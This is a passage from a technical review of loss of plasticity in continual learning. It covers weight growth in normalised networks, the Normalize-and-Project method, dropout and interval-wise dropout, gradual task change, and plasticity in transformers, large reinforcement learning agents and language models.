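This property, scale invariance, has two consequences for the gradient. Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives

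∇L(c·w) = ∇L(w) / c

so doubling the weights halves the gradient. Differentiating with respect to c instead, and then setting c = 1, gives

w · ∇L(w) = 0

The gradient is perpendicular to the weights because moving along w changes only its length, which doesn't affect the loss.

Infinitely small perpendicular steps would turn w without lengthening it. But real steps have a finite size, and by Pythagoras' theorem a step of SGD with gradient g gives

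‖w − αg‖² = ‖w‖² + α²‖g‖²

The right-hand side is larger than ‖w‖² unless the gradient is zero, so every update with a nonzero gradient increases the weight norm, whatever the task and whether or not the update reduces the loss.

Only the direction of w affects the output, so what counts is how far an update turns it. Lyle and colleagues define the effective learning rate as

for SGD: α / ‖w‖²

for steps of fixed length: α / ‖w‖

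The size of Adam's updates is nearly independent of the gradient's scale, so if the weights feeding a normalisation layer double in length, their effective learning rate roughly halves. Under SGD it falls to a quarter, because the gradient halves as well.

Suppose that the weights have a typical size of 0.03 and that Adam moves each one by 0.001 per update, always perpendicular to the current weights. After 60,000 updates, the length of one task in Online Permuted MNIST, the typical size is

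√(0.03² + 60,000 × 0.001²) ≈ 0.25

At the start, each step was 3.3% of the typical weight, and it is now 0.4%, about an eighth as much. The calculation continues in the table.

| Updates | Tasks | Typical weight | Step relative to weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | – | 0.044 | 2.3% |
| 60,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.41% |
| 3 million | 50 | 1.7 | 0.058% |
| 48 million | 800 | 6.9 | 0.014% |

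The weights grow in proportion to √t, where t is the number of updates, because perpendicular steps of fixed length add up that way. (An appendix to the paper on effective learning rates instead gives growth in proportion to t.) Real growth will differ because Adam scales each weight's gradient separately, so its steps are not exactly perpendicular. Momentum makes little difference to the estimate. When gradients change sign at random, it shortens each step but makes successive steps point in similar directions, which roughly compensates.

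A larger step size doesn't solve the problem. With α = 0.01 instead of 0.001, the typical weight after 60,000 updates is about 2.4 and the relative step is again 0.41%. After enough updates, the relative step is about 1/√t for any α, because larger steps also make the weights grow faster.

With SGD, the weights grow more slowly than with Adam because the gradient shrinks as they lengthen. If the gradient changes for no other reason, their length grows in proportion to the fourth root of t. SGD's effective learning rate is inversely proportional to the square of that length, so its relative step also shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. Weight growth can therefore affect a normalised network with either optimiser, including the network with online normalisation on permuted MNIST, which used plain SGD.

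Experiments show the predicted slowdown. When Lyle and colleagues trained normalised networks for 15 million updates on random labels that kept changing, the networks got gradually worse at learning new tasks as their weights grew. They also trained a network with layer normalisation on CIFAR-10 images, changing the random labels 500 times. Its weights grew, the gradients of its outputs shrank, and it learned later tasks less well. When they scaled the weights back to their original length after every task, without changing their direction, the network learned as well as a fresh one for hundreds of tasks. Since this rescaling doesn't change what a scale-invariant network computes, the result is strong evidence that weight growth caused the decline.

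### Normalize-and-Project

Lyle and colleagues turned this rescaling into a general method called Normalize-and-Project, or NaP:

1. Put layer normalisation before every nonlinear activation function, and remove the bias terms that its learned shift makes redundant.
2. Record the length of each layer's weights at the start of training.
3. Update the network as usual.
4. Multiply each layer's weights by their starting length divided by their current length, then return to step 3.

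In the worked example, the fourth step would multiply weights of 0.25 by about 0.12 to bring them back to 0.03. This rescaling need not follow every update. In Rainbow agents, rescaling once every 1,000 updates gave nearly the same results as rescaling after each one.

The learned scale and shift in each normalisation layer can also drift. In ReLU networks, rescaling both together doesn't change the output if another normalisation layer follows. Instead of rescaling them, the team pulled them mildly towards their starting values of 1 for the scale and 0 for the shift in its continual learning tests. It usually left both unconstrained in shorter runs on a single task.

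The team tested NaP on 200 successive sets of random labels, over 20 million updates, with a small convolutional network and a fully connected one. They also combined it with several other methods for preserving plasticity, including L2 regularisation, shrink and perturb, and leaky ReLU units. Some of these worked much better than others without NaP, but adding it improved almost all of them and narrowed the differences. The exception was ReDo, which reinitialises inactive units and may need a different rule for choosing them in a normalised network.

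NaP, which is designed to protect plasticity, did little or no harm to accuracy when networks were trained only once. On ImageNet, it reached 77.26%, compared with 77.08% for the standard network and 77.45% for one with extra normalisation but no rescaling. On CIFAR-10, NaP reached 94.64% and the standard network 94.65%.

### Why weaker updates can help a single run

Keeping the effective learning rate constant sometimes made reinforcement learning worse. On Atari, Rainbow agents with NaP often scored lower than agents with layer normalisation whose weights could grow, and in some games failed to improve at all. The growing weights had been acting as a learning rate schedule, although the stated learning rate never changed.

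Value learning may need such a schedule because an agent has to distinguish actions whose expected rewards differ only slightly. Large updates keep disturbing its estimates, so it may never learn these small differences. Lyle and colleagues suggest that this could explain why weight decay often harms agents like Rainbow, since it keeps the weights small and therefore the effective learning rate high.

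To replace the lost schedule, NaP's learning rate was reduced linearly from 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ over the first half of training. This reduction, about 60-fold, is slightly larger than weight growth usually produces. With the schedule, NaP did better across 57 games than standard Rainbow, Rainbow with layer normalisation and NaP without a schedule.

When the learning rate decayed quickly, the agent made quick early progress but often plateaued early. When it decayed over the whole run, progress was slow until a sharp improvement near the end. When the team moved the end of the decay, the rise in scores often moved with it. This suggests that the agent had to reach a particular learning rate before it could master some part of the game.

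A schedule that suits one game can harm an agent that then has to learn another. The team trained Rainbow twice through the ten-game Atari sequence from the study by Abbas and colleagues. At each change of game, they reset every agent's optimiser and restarted its learning rate schedule. On the second pass, agents with NaP learned about as well as newly initialised networks. Standard Rainbow did poorly, with or without layer normalisation.

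Restarting the learning rate schedule cannot fully restore the effective learning rate of a normalised network whose weights have already grown. With NaP, restarting the schedule for each game gives the agent large effective updates at the start of the game and small ones at the end. However, the experiment depended on knowing when the game changed, and many continual learners are not told when their task changes.

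In a single run, weight growth may provide a useful, unplanned decay in the effective learning rate. When training continues, this decay never resets, and its speed depends on the number of past updates rather than on how much the network still has to learn.

Kastner and colleagues describe a 2025 reinforcement learning agent that performed better by projecting its weights onto a sphere at every update, much as NaP does. They also cite work from the same year that links the success of normalised agents to a better-conditioned loss surface, meaning its curvature is more even across directions.

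### Normalised networks that still lose plasticity

In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026) give the strongest recent evidence that normalisation is not a complete remedy for loss of plasticity. They trained networks with Adam on 500 tasks each from Continual ImageNet and a shorter version of permuted MNIST, then compared each network's accuracy late in the sequence with that of a fresh network trained the same way. The table shows how many percentage points the continuing network was behind at a learning rate of 0.001, averaged over ten runs.

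| Network | Continual ImageNet | Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 28.2 | 8.1 |
| Layer normalisation | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Batch normalisation | 11.0 | 9.3 |

On Continual ImageNet, both types of normalisation narrowed the gap between the continually trained network and a fresh one, but the gap remained large. On permuted MNIST, the normalised networks fell slightly further behind their fresh counterparts than the network without normalisation did. Normalisation often speeds up learning, so it may have made the fresh networks more accurate, and the wider gap does not necessarily mean that the continually trained networks were less accurate.

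Choosing the learning rate separately for layer normalisation still left gaps of 17.1 and 10.5 points. Nakatsuka and Kubo say they have not examined why this differs from the favourable results of Lyle and colleagues in 2023.

Learning rates and L2 regularisation may explain much of the difference from the results in *Disentangling the Causes*. The fully connected and residual networks there used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a hundredth of the rate in the table. The growth formula predicts that weights of typical size 0.03 would grow by only about 8% over 1.5 million updates at that rate. At 0.001, the same growth would take 150 updates. The networks also had an L2 penalty to limit weight growth. This explanation is a conjecture, but the learning rate clearly mattered in Nakatsuka and Kubo's experiments as well. Their network without normalisation lost no plasticity on Continual ImageNet at a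 rate of 0.0001, although its average accuracy was only 75%.

In one test on Continual ImageNet, they took the network with layer normalisation and subtracted from each input and hidden signal its average over many examples. The gap fell from 17.8 points to 1.3 and was no longer consistent enough across runs to meet their criterion for loss of plasticity. This centring does not limit the length of the weights, so weight growth and the resulting fall in effective learning rate probably did not cause most of the gap.

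Centring could help because layer normalisation balances the units within each example, not the values of one unit across examples. It prevents all the units from moving down together, but one unit can still lie below the rest on every example. If a layer has two units whose inputs are 5 and 1 on every image, their mean is 3 and the normalised values are 1 and −1. A ReLU that follows would then always output zero for the second unit.

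On permuted MNIST, centring reduced the layer-normalised network's gap only from 10.5 points to 8.8. For batch normalisation, Nakatsuka and Kubo fixed the learned shift at zero so that it could not push units towards negative values, but the gaps grew to 12.9 points on Continual ImageNet and 12.2 on permuted MNIST. They conclude that the gradual drift of units towards negative inputs, their proposed explanation, cannot account for these losses.

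Fixing the overall length of the weights also does not stop their singular values from becoming uneven, which is the cause of plasticity loss that Kastner and colleagues identified. The ratio of a weight matrix's largest to smallest singular value measures this unevenness, and NaP does not limit it. Kastner and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network whose weights keep a constant length. If a new task needs the weakest directions of both layers, the time to learn it grows at least with the logarithm of the smaller of the two layers' ratios.

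One paper compared normalisation layers and NaP with SingularClip, which periodically moves every singular value into a fixed range. Over 30 runs on five problems, including permuted MNIST and Continual ImageNet, SingularClip had the highest accuracy during training. The other methods, apart from periodic resets, lost more plasticity, either declining or plateauing early. The comparison comes from SingularClip's developers, but the result fits their analysis that controlling the length of the weights leaves one source of plasticity loss untouched.

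Layer normalisation can still be enough when an agent makes few network updates per time step. Kastner and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous control, with layer normalisation on simulated robots. With one update per time step, this agent did better than agents that also used periodic resets or SingularClip. Resets and SingularClip became more useful with four or eight updates per time step.

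### Why online and layer normalisation may give different results

No study has fairly compared the three types of normalisation on the same long problem. The table summarises the main tests with changing data.

| Type | Changing image tasks | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | helps with random labels, but large gaps on Continual ImageNet and permuted MNIST | interferes with learning on Atari |
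| Layer | helps with random labels, but large gaps on Continual ImageNet and permuted MNIST | usually helps, though not in every benchmark |
| Online | helps early on permuted MNIST, then does harm | no test in these studies |

In *Disentangling the Causes*, Lyle and colleagues found a difference between batch and layer normalisation on Atari. Layer normalisation gave modest but consistent improvements to Rainbow and to C51, an agent that predicts a distribution of future rewards. Both types helped in supervised tasks, and the batch-normalised CIFAR-100 network kept its plasticity with continual backpropagation.

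The simplest explanation for the poor result with online normalisation is that nothing limited the weights, which kept growing throughout a long run of 48 million updates. The layer-normalised networks that stayed accurate for 40 million updates had L2 regularisation, while those without it declined. If so, layer normalisation might also have failed in the original comparison. The explanation fits the early benefit and later decline of online normalisation, but nobody in these studies tested whether rescaling the weights would have prevented the decline.

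Weight growth does not easily explain why the number of dead units also rose, since smaller effective updates should change units more slowly and make them less likely to die suddenly. Part of the explanation may be that online normalisation treats each unit separately. With layer normalisation, a unit that outputs zero on every image can still receive gradient through the other units in its layer, but with online normalisation it cannot. Batch normalisation has the same limitation when a unit is silent on a whole batch. Plain SGD would also do little to enlarge any small gradient that did reach the unit.

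Out-of-date averages are another possible cause, because only online normalisation relies on past examples during training. If a task change moves a unit's typical input from 0 to −3 while the average is still 0, the unit will be inactive on most images until the average adjusts. Dohare and colleagues counted dead units at the start of each task, so their count may include some units that soon recovered. These temporarily inactive units would explain the lower accuracy only if they recovered slowly or their inactivity did lasting damage.

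## Why does dropout not protect plasticity?

Dropout trains many overlapping smaller networks inside one large one. The best available explanation for why it doesn't prevent loss of plasticity is that all of these smaller networks lose plasticity too. This explanation is less convincing for why dropout made the loss worse on Online Permuted MNIST, where weight size, dead units and effective rank with dropout stayed close to their values with plain SGD. Later tests suggest that any extra harm depends on the dropout probability and the rest of the training set-up.

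### Subnetworks that all lose plasticity

Park, Han and colleagues propose this explanation in *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (ICML, July 2025). Each subnetwork is what remains of the network after dropout removes a random set of units. Averaging over the subnetworks helps on unseen data, but it cannot restore plasticity if every one of them has become harder to train.

The subnetworks are also smaller than the full network. Dropout with probability p keeps about 1 − p of the units in each hidden layer and (1 − p)² of the weights between two such layers, so p = 0.5 leaves about half the units and a quarter of the weights. Smaller networks tend to lose plasticity faster. Lyle and colleagues (2023) found that wider networks lost less, although even the largest that fitted on one graphics processor lost some. Lewandowski and colleagues found that extra width or depth only delayed the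 loss.

To test the idea, Park and colleagues trained an 8-layer network with 512 hidden units to memorise random labels for 1,400 MNIST images. They changed the labels 50 times, trained the network for 100 passes through the images each time, and measured how far accuracy fell below its level on the first task. Accuracy fell further at higher dropout probabilities. At the end of every pass, they also sampled ten subnetworks, trained them on a new task for another 100 passes and averaged their final accuracy. The subnetworks also lost trainability, and lost more at higher dropout probabilities.

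This fits the explanation, but the subnetworks share weights, so they are not independent examples of plasticity loss. Damage to the full network will show up in its subnetworks whether or not dropout caused it. A better test of the size effect would be to train a narrower network without dropout and see whether it loses plasticity as fast.

The smaller size of the subnetworks that dropout trains is probably not enough to explain the result on Online Permuted MNIST. At the plotted dropout probability of 0.1, a typical subnetwork had 1,800 units per layer instead of 2,000, whereas Dohare and colleagues saw an effect of width across networks ranging from 100 to 10,000 units per layer.

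### Better accuracy without restored plasticity

Dropout can improve a network's accuracy on unseen data while barely changing its loss of plasticity. Park and colleagues tested this with a warm start. They trained an 18-layer residual network on 10% of CIFAR-100 for 1,000 passes, reset the optimiser, and then trained the network on the full dataset for 100 passes. They compared this network with one trained from scratch on the full dataset for 100 passes.

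Dropout raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points after the warm start and by 10.1 points when training from scratch. A network trained from scratch has not lost plasticity, so its gain must come from better generalisation. If dropout also repaired the damage from the warm start, the warm-started network should have gained much more.

Suppose that, without dropout, the warm-started network reached 50% and the other 60%. Fully restoring plasticity would raise the first to 60% and leave the second unchanged. The gains from dropout would instead raise them to 60.9% and 70.1%, narrowing the gap only from 10 points to 9.2.

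The paper also gives 10.9 points for the network without dropout, so these numbers may really be the gaps between warm-started and fresh networks. Either way, dropout narrowed the gap by only 0.8 points.

The same pattern appeared when the team added the classes of CIFAR-100 and of TinyImageNet, a larger image dataset, in 20 steps. At first, networks with dropout were more accurate than networks retrained from scratch at each step, but their lead shrank as training continued. Better generalisation can therefore hide a loss of plasticity for a while.

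### Does dropout add to the loss?

Dropout makes it harder to memorise training data, and random labels can only be memorised, so lower training accuracy with dropout does not by itself show a loss of plasticity. Park and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell from its level on the first task. This removes any reduction in accuracy from dropout that stays constant across tasks, but the reduction may grow as a network learns more slowly.

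Lyle and colleagues found that networks with reduced plasticity learned more slowly, rather than getting stuck early at a high loss. Suppose a plain network needs 40 passes to memorise its first set of labels and a network with dropout needs 80. If both later need 50% more passes, they take 60 and 120. With a limit of 100 passes, only the network with dropout fails to finish, so it appears to have lost more plasticity although both have slowed by the same proportion.

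Online Permuted MNIST has a related problem because it scores each image as it arrives during training. If dropout is active during scoring, the missing units cause extra mistakes. When a signal is the sum of n equal contributions, dropout makes it vary by a fraction of about

√(p / (n(1 − p)))

At p = 0.1, dropout disturbs the output by about 3% when 100 units contribute to it and 17% when four do. The same dropout probability therefore disturbs the output more as units die. Accuracy could then fall faster with dropout than without it, even if the network's ability to learn declined at the same rate in both cases. Switching dropout off before scoring would remove this effect.

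In later tests, well-tuned dropout often did little harm. Park and colleagues ran 800 permuted MNIST tasks in batches of 512 images and 200 tasks with random labels, and chose the best of seven dropout probabilities from 0.01 to 0.3. Dropout did not reduce the loss of plasticity in most settings. With Adam at a step size of 0.001, it had no effect on random labels but gave a slight improvement on permuted MNIST.

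On permuted MNIST, the best dropout probability for SGD with a step size of 0.03 was 0.25. It did better than 0.01, which is almost no dropout, so dropout probably did no harm there. But each setting had only five runs, so 0.25 may have come out best partly by chance.

The evidence that dropout fails to protect plasticity is stronger than the evidence that it causes extra loss of plasticity. High dropout probabilities looked harmful in two studies, but neither fully separated lasting damage from the direct harm of training with missing units.

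### Why random noise is not enough

Random changes to the weights can preserve plasticity, as shrink-and-perturb and continual backpropagation show. Dropout only switches random units off for one update, and the weights still change only through their gradients. This difference may be one reason why dropout's randomness doesn't help more.

Dropout can solve one problem, which is that some units become clones, with the same outputs and the same error signals. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) prove in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* that gradient descent cannot separate cloned units, because their weights receive matching updates. Dropout can separate them by removing one clone while the other keeps learning.

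The team tested this by training a network, making a wider copy in which each unit had clones, and training the copy further. The clones stayed together under SGD but separated when dropout was used.

Dropout did less well when the loss of plasticity arose naturally. Joudaki and colleagues describe its role as "mixed or even detrimental" on a regression problem with slowly flipping input bits. They suggest it may prevent some forms of plasticity loss but also make it harder for a network to consolidate new knowledge.

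Dropout is also a poor way to revive dead units. Dohare and colleagues note that in Online Permuted MNIST, where pixel values are never negative, a dead first-layer unit never recovers. Dropping other hidden units doesn't change its input. In later layers, dropping some inputs might briefly activate a unit whose total input is just below zero, but not one whose total is far below zero. In the 8-layer network with dropout, the median input to the last hidden layer was close to −2,500 by the 30th task. Park and colleagues did not plot the same network without dropout, so dropout may not have caused this shift.

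Researchers still disagree about how to classify dropout. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) lists it among methods that counter loss of plasticity by adding noise or diversity. The experiments with cloned units support this classification, but the results on changing tasks mostly do not.

### Dropping positive and negative inputs at different rates

Park and colleagues developed interval-wise dropout, or AID, as an alternative to both ordinary dropout and the ReLU function. The full method divides a unit's possible inputs into ranges and gives each range its own dropout probability. The simpler version in their experiments has one setting, p, and works as follows:

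1. Calculate the unit's pre-activation x, which is its total input before any activation function.
2. If x is positive, pass it on with probability p and otherwise output zero.
3. If x is negative, pass it on with probability 1 − p and otherwise output zero.
4. At test time, remove the randomness by multiplying positive values by p and negative values by 1 − p.

With p = 0.9, an input of 2 passes through 90% of the time and an input of −2 only 10% of the time. At test time, these inputs become 1.8 and −0.2. Setting p = 1 gives an ordinary ReLU, while p = 0.5 treats both signs alike and so makes the test-time network linear. Park and colleagues wanted to make networks behave more linearly because earlier studies had found that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity.

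The method also gives dead units a way to recover. If a unit's input is negative on every example, a ReLU blocks all of its gradient, but with this method and p = 0.9, the gradient can still pass through for about one example in ten.

AID did better than ordinary dropout in the main comparisons:

| Test | Ordinary dropout | AID |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted pixels and random labels | no protection in most settings | high accuracy throughout |
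| Warm start on CIFAR-100 | gap almost unchanged | much smaller gap |
| Classes added in 20 steps | early lead over retraining shrinks | lead lasts throughout |
| One training run on CIFAR-100 | 65.1% accuracy | 69.0% accuracy |

In the single run, a network with neither method reached 58.1%. AID therefore also improves ordinary generalisation, but the warm-start test, where the paper reports 3.3 points for AID and 10.9 for the plain network, suggests that this is not its only benefit.

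The team supports the link to linear networks with a theorem about networks with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, each with n rows and n columns. For squared error, the average training loss with AID is at least the loss of the test-time network plus

4p(1 − p) / (n(2p − 1)²) · ‖W₂(½W₁x) − W₂r(W₁x)‖²

Here x is the network's input, and r is the test-time activation function, with slope p for positive values and 1 − p for negative ones. The expression inside the double bars is the difference between a linear network's output and the actual network's output, so the penalty is zero when they match. Ordinary dropout with ReLU gives a different penalty, which depends on the size of the output rather than its distance from a linear network's.

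The theorem does not cover deeper networks, and it doesn't prove that AID preserves plasticity when tasks change. It also gives only a lower bound. In the proof, the exact extra loss is

p(1 − p) · Σ vⱼ²‖wⱼ‖²

where vⱼ is the input to hidden unit j and wⱼ contains its outgoing weights. A network can reduce this sum by spreading its output over more units, without becoming more linear.

The best settings also cast doubt on linearity as the main explanation. For permuted MNIST, the best value with both optimisers was p = 0.99, which gives test-time slopes of 0.99 and 0.01, almost the same as a ReLU. The benefit more likely comes from gradients occasionally passing through units with negative inputs.

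Two other results support this. DropReLU, an older method that sometimes lets negative inputs through but never drops positive ones, also kept its accuracy high in all the trainability tests. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* also finds that the way an activation function treats negative inputs is important for plasticity. AID's success is therefore only weak evidence for dropout itself.

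AID also helped in reinforcement learning. Park and colleagues trained DQN on 17 Atari games for 10 million frames, with four times the usual number of updates per step. AID scored higher than the standard agent overall but slightly lower in some games, including Pong and Qbert. They did not test ordinary dropout, and they chose between two values of p for each game, which gave AID some advantage.

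### Where ordinary dropout has helped

Dropout's clearest benefit in continual learning is that networks forget less. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Dropout as an Implicit Gating Mechanism For Continual Learning*, trained small networks on five permuted MNIST tasks in sequence, then tested them on all five. With a dropout probability of 0.5, accuracy on the first task was 88.2%, compared with 60.6% for plain SGD, but accuracy on the newest task was lower, at 89.9% compared with 92.4%.

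One study attributes dropout's ability to reduce forgetting to gating, in which different tasks come to use different units. Training on a new task then disturbs fewer of the units that earlier tasks need. The study also found that fewer units remained free as tasks accumulated, which could make later tasks harder to learn.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout, because Mirzadeh and colleagues also lowered the learning rate after each task only in the runs with dropout. They say that lowering it greatly helped the networks retain old tasks, but it could also explain some of the lower accuracy on the newest task. Five tasks are also too few to show what would happen over hundreds.

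Park and colleagues also found that dropout, DropReLU and AID all did well when networks received new images in ten stages and could not revisit old ones. They link this to reduced forgetting. Dropout may therefore be worth using when a network needs to remember old data, even if it doesn't help preserve plasticity.

In reinforcement learning, dropout has worked well with layer normalisation. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced DroQ, which uses both in the networks that estimate future rewards. Dropout alone made the loss and gradients fluctuate more, and layer normalisation reduced these fluctuations. The combination improved performance, especially on complex simulated robots such as Ant and Humanoid.

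According to *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026), DroQ needs about as little experience as REDQ, a method that trains a large group of value networks, but only about as much computation as soft actor-critic. The paper also cites a 2019 finding that dropout and batch normalisation can improve generalisation on CoinRun, a video game benchmark. These results concern learning efficiency and generalisation, so dropout can have both benefits and still fail to keep a network trainable over a long sequence of tasks.

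## Does the finding hold for gradual change, larger networks and language models?

Loss of plasticity also occurs in transformers, in large reinforcement learning networks and in language models with hundreds of millions of weights. It is much smaller when tasks change smoothly, and it starts later in larger language models. Hardly any studies have tested whether Adam, normalisation and dropout make loss of plasticity worse under these conditions. Most of the newer studies use Adam and normalisation throughout.

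### When one task blends into the next

Most benchmarks for plasticity replace one task with another all at once, but real data often change more smoothly. The word "sick", for example, came to mean "cool" while people went on using it to mean "ill". In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (February 2026), Liu and Mou tested how much of the loss comes from abrupt changes. They moved a mixing weight a from 0 to 1 in equal steps, using whichever of these methods suited the task:

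- For random labels, they blended the old labels into a uniform distribution over all the classes, then blended that into the new labels. Halfway through, every class was equally correct for every image.
- For scrambled pixels, they averaged the two versions of each image, (1 − a)·old + a·new.
- For tasks whose examples did not correspond, they took a share 1 − a of the training data from the old task and a share a from the new one.

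A step of 1 is an ordinary abrupt change. The main experiments used steps of 0.02, or 50 small changes between one task and the next.

When tasks changed abruptly, a fully connected network at first memorised random labels for 5,120 MNIST images perfectly, but after 50 tasks it did no better than guessing. Changing tasks in steps of 0.5 reduced the decline, and steps of 0.02 kept accuracy almost perfect, with a slight loss after task 35. A small language model had to learn a new letter code in each task. Abrupt changes also began to harm this model, after about 12 tasks, but steps of 0.02 did not. On scrambled images of handwritten characters, abrupt changes lowered accuracy by only about 10 percentage points over 100 tasks, so there was less decline for gradual change to prevent.

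The fully connected network collapsed under abrupt changes despite having layer normalisation. Adding L2 regularisation did not slow the collapse, although Lyle and colleagues had found that the combination worked well at a much lower learning rate. An 18-layer residual network with both batch normalisation and L2 regularisation, however, kept nearly perfect accuracy.

Liu and Mou also prove that gradient descent can follow a solution that moves in small enough steps. They assume each small change turns the loss f(θ) into f(Wθ), where W is close to the identity matrix. The best weights then move by at most a small fraction ε of their length. If they stay inside the same basin, a region where the loss curves upwards in every direction around its minimum, gradient descent reaches them again.

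The proof has limited use for very long sequences because it guarantees only that the radius of the basin is at least 1 − ε times its previous value after each change. With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed radius falls to 61% of its original value after 50 changes and to less than 1% after 500 changes (ten tasks). The assumption also means that a solution as good as the old one always exists nearby, which may not be true of real tasks. The theorem covers gradient descent, but every experiment used Adam.

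### Why slow change did damage in a smaller problem

In Slowly-Changing Regression, only one input bit flips at a time, yet networks with five hidden units still lost plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* confirms this for a network with two hidden layers of five units, trained with Adam and a flip every 1,000 examples. The network's ability to learn rose quickly at first, then gradually declined over 1,000 flips.

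The problem changes less gradually than its name suggests. Each of the 100 units that produce the correct answer switches on when at least 16 of the 22 input bits match its weights. With random weights, the chance of this for a given input is

P(at least 16 of 22 match) ≈ 2.6%

so about 2.6 of the 100 units are on. Flipping one particular bit turns a unit off if that bit matches and exactly 15 of the other 21 do, which has a chance of

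½ · C(21, 15) / 2²¹ ≈ 1.3%

where C(21, 15) is the number of ways to choose 15 bits from 21. A single flip therefore turns off about half of the active units, on average, and turns on as many others. The input changes by one bit in 22, but about half of the terms in the correct answer change. Liu and Mou's steps of 0.02 changed the targets far less.

Liu and Mou's fully connected network had 256 units per layer and, unlike the five-unit regression network, could fit each task completely. It was also trained on only 50 tasks, compared with 300 flips in the original regression experiment, so the slight loss after task 35 might have grown in a longer run.

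On permuted MNIST, Dohare and colleagues still saw a decline with SGD when the pixel order changed only once every million images, though each change was abrupt rather than gradual.

Smooth change could help Adam in particular, because its updates can become too large when gradients suddenly grow. If a network is almost certain of an old label and that label becomes wrong, the gradient at that label's output jumps from near 0 to about 1. With ten classes and labels that change in steps of 0.02, it jumps only to about 0.036. Frequent small jumps also leave Adam's second-moment estimate less time to fall between them. However, smooth change might help SGD just as much, and Liu and Mou did not test this. The stage with uniform labels may also help, because it reduces the network's confidence in the old labels before it learns new ones.

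### Vision transformers

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention module, which combines information from different parts of the input, and a feed-forward module, which processes each part separately. Language models have this structure, and vision transformers apply it to patches of an image. Most transformers use layer normalisation and have skip connections around each module.

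In *Vision Transformers That Never Stop Learning*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that vision transformers lose plasticity, most severely in the feed-forward modules. Reinitialising weights did not solve the problem, but methods that regulated the updates worked better. This suggests that the optimiser matters in transformers, but it does not test whether Adam does more harm than SGD.

A transformer can also lose plasticity without layer normalisation. Nakatsuka and Kubo trained an image transformer with two blocks and no normalisation, and it became worse at adapting in their five runs. At task 30, resetting the output layer to zero removed the delay in learning. From task 60 onwards, no change to the output layer or the last feed-forward module reversed the loss in all five runs. They had attributed the loss in simpler networks to units drifting towards negative inputs, but that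 explanation did not meet their own criteria here, and four of their eight advance predictions failed. Mechanisms found in small ReLU networks may therefore not apply to transformers.

One small experiment varied normalisation. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) compared four ways of training a four-block transformer on CIFAR-10 images with changing pixel orders: ordinary training, layer normalisation, layer normalisation with weight decay, and a new optimiser called AdamO. At learning rates where ordinary training deteriorated, AdamO stayed stable and was more robust than both versions with layer normalisation. AdamO also kept gradients spread more evenly across directions. The paper calls this study preliminary, and the results do not show that layer normalisation did harm.

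### Large reinforcement learning networks

In reinforcement learning, making a network larger can make its problems worse. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained agents with about 2 million to 80 million weights. Their main agent, PQN, learns the value of each action and relies on layer normalisation for stability. Its usual optimiser is RAdam, a variant of Adam.

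On Atari games, agents with shallow networks scored well, but performance collapsed in deeper ones. The deeper networks had more inactive units, features of lower rank, smaller gradients and an almost flat loss surface. To separate the effect of depth from that of changing data, the team trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with either fixed or periodically shuffled labels. Deep and shallow classifiers both learned the fixed labels, but after each shuffle the shallow ones partly recovered and the deep ones did not.

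The collapse of deep PQN networks happened despite layer normalisation. Replacing RAdam with an optimiser called Kron prevented it without any other change, so the choice of optimiser clearly mattered. Unlike Adam, Kron also estimates how weights affect one another. In simplified form, its update is

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α·H⁻¹·gₜ

where H is a matrix describing the curvature of the loss. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the full matrix would have about 69 billion entries. Kron approximates it with two much smaller matrices, each 512 by 512.

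In the analysis by Prakash and colleagues, gradient descent learns slowly in flat directions because each step multiplies the error there by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size and the curvature λ is close to zero. Multiplying the gradient by the exact inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, would cancel λ and change the factor to 1 − α in every direction with some curvature. This could explain why Kron copes better as the loss surface flattens, but Kron approximates H⁻¹ imperfectly, and Prakash and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

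Creus Castanyer and colleagues tried several other optimisers with PQN and PPO. Only Kron consistently worked as networks grew. AdaBelief, which shortens a weight's steps when its gradients differ from their running average, was somewhat robust. Shampoo and Apollo, which like Kron use information about curvature, performed poorly even after extensive tuning, so using curvature is not enough by itself.

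Kron also did better in SimBa, a network design for robot control that already includes normalisation and skip connections. The team trained SimBa networks of about 4.5 million to 120 million weights with soft actor-critic and DDPG, another algorithm for continuous control. Larger networks scored lower with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, but usually scored higher with Kron.

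The team's full method combined Kron with extra skip connections that carry image features directly to every later layer. PQN with both changes beat the original in 90% of the full set of Atari games, with a median improvement of 83%. The same changes plus layer normalisation improved PPO in about 84% of games, with a median improvement of 31%. These results come from three runs per game. Kron also needs more computation than standard optimisers.

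This is the best evidence at this scale that an optimiser related to Adam can be a poor choice for changing data. But these optimisers were compared with Kron, not SGD, and Adam was not tested with equal decay rates. Many of the deep networks also learned badly from early in training, rather than learning well for a long time and then declining.

In the earlier image experiments, wider networks lost plasticity more slowly, so greater size seemed to help. The reinforcement learning networks grew in depth as well as width, and their standard versions had no skip connections. Gradients pass through more layers in a deeper network, so a larger network may have more capacity for new learning, but that capacity may be harder to use.

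### Language models trained on a cycle of languages

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of eight sizes on a long sequence of tasks made from real text. The models had from 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that represents the vocabulary. Each task used 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of new text in one language, and the languages followed a fixed cycle of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. Some runs lasted 48 cycles, or 384 tasks and about 1.9 trillion tokens.

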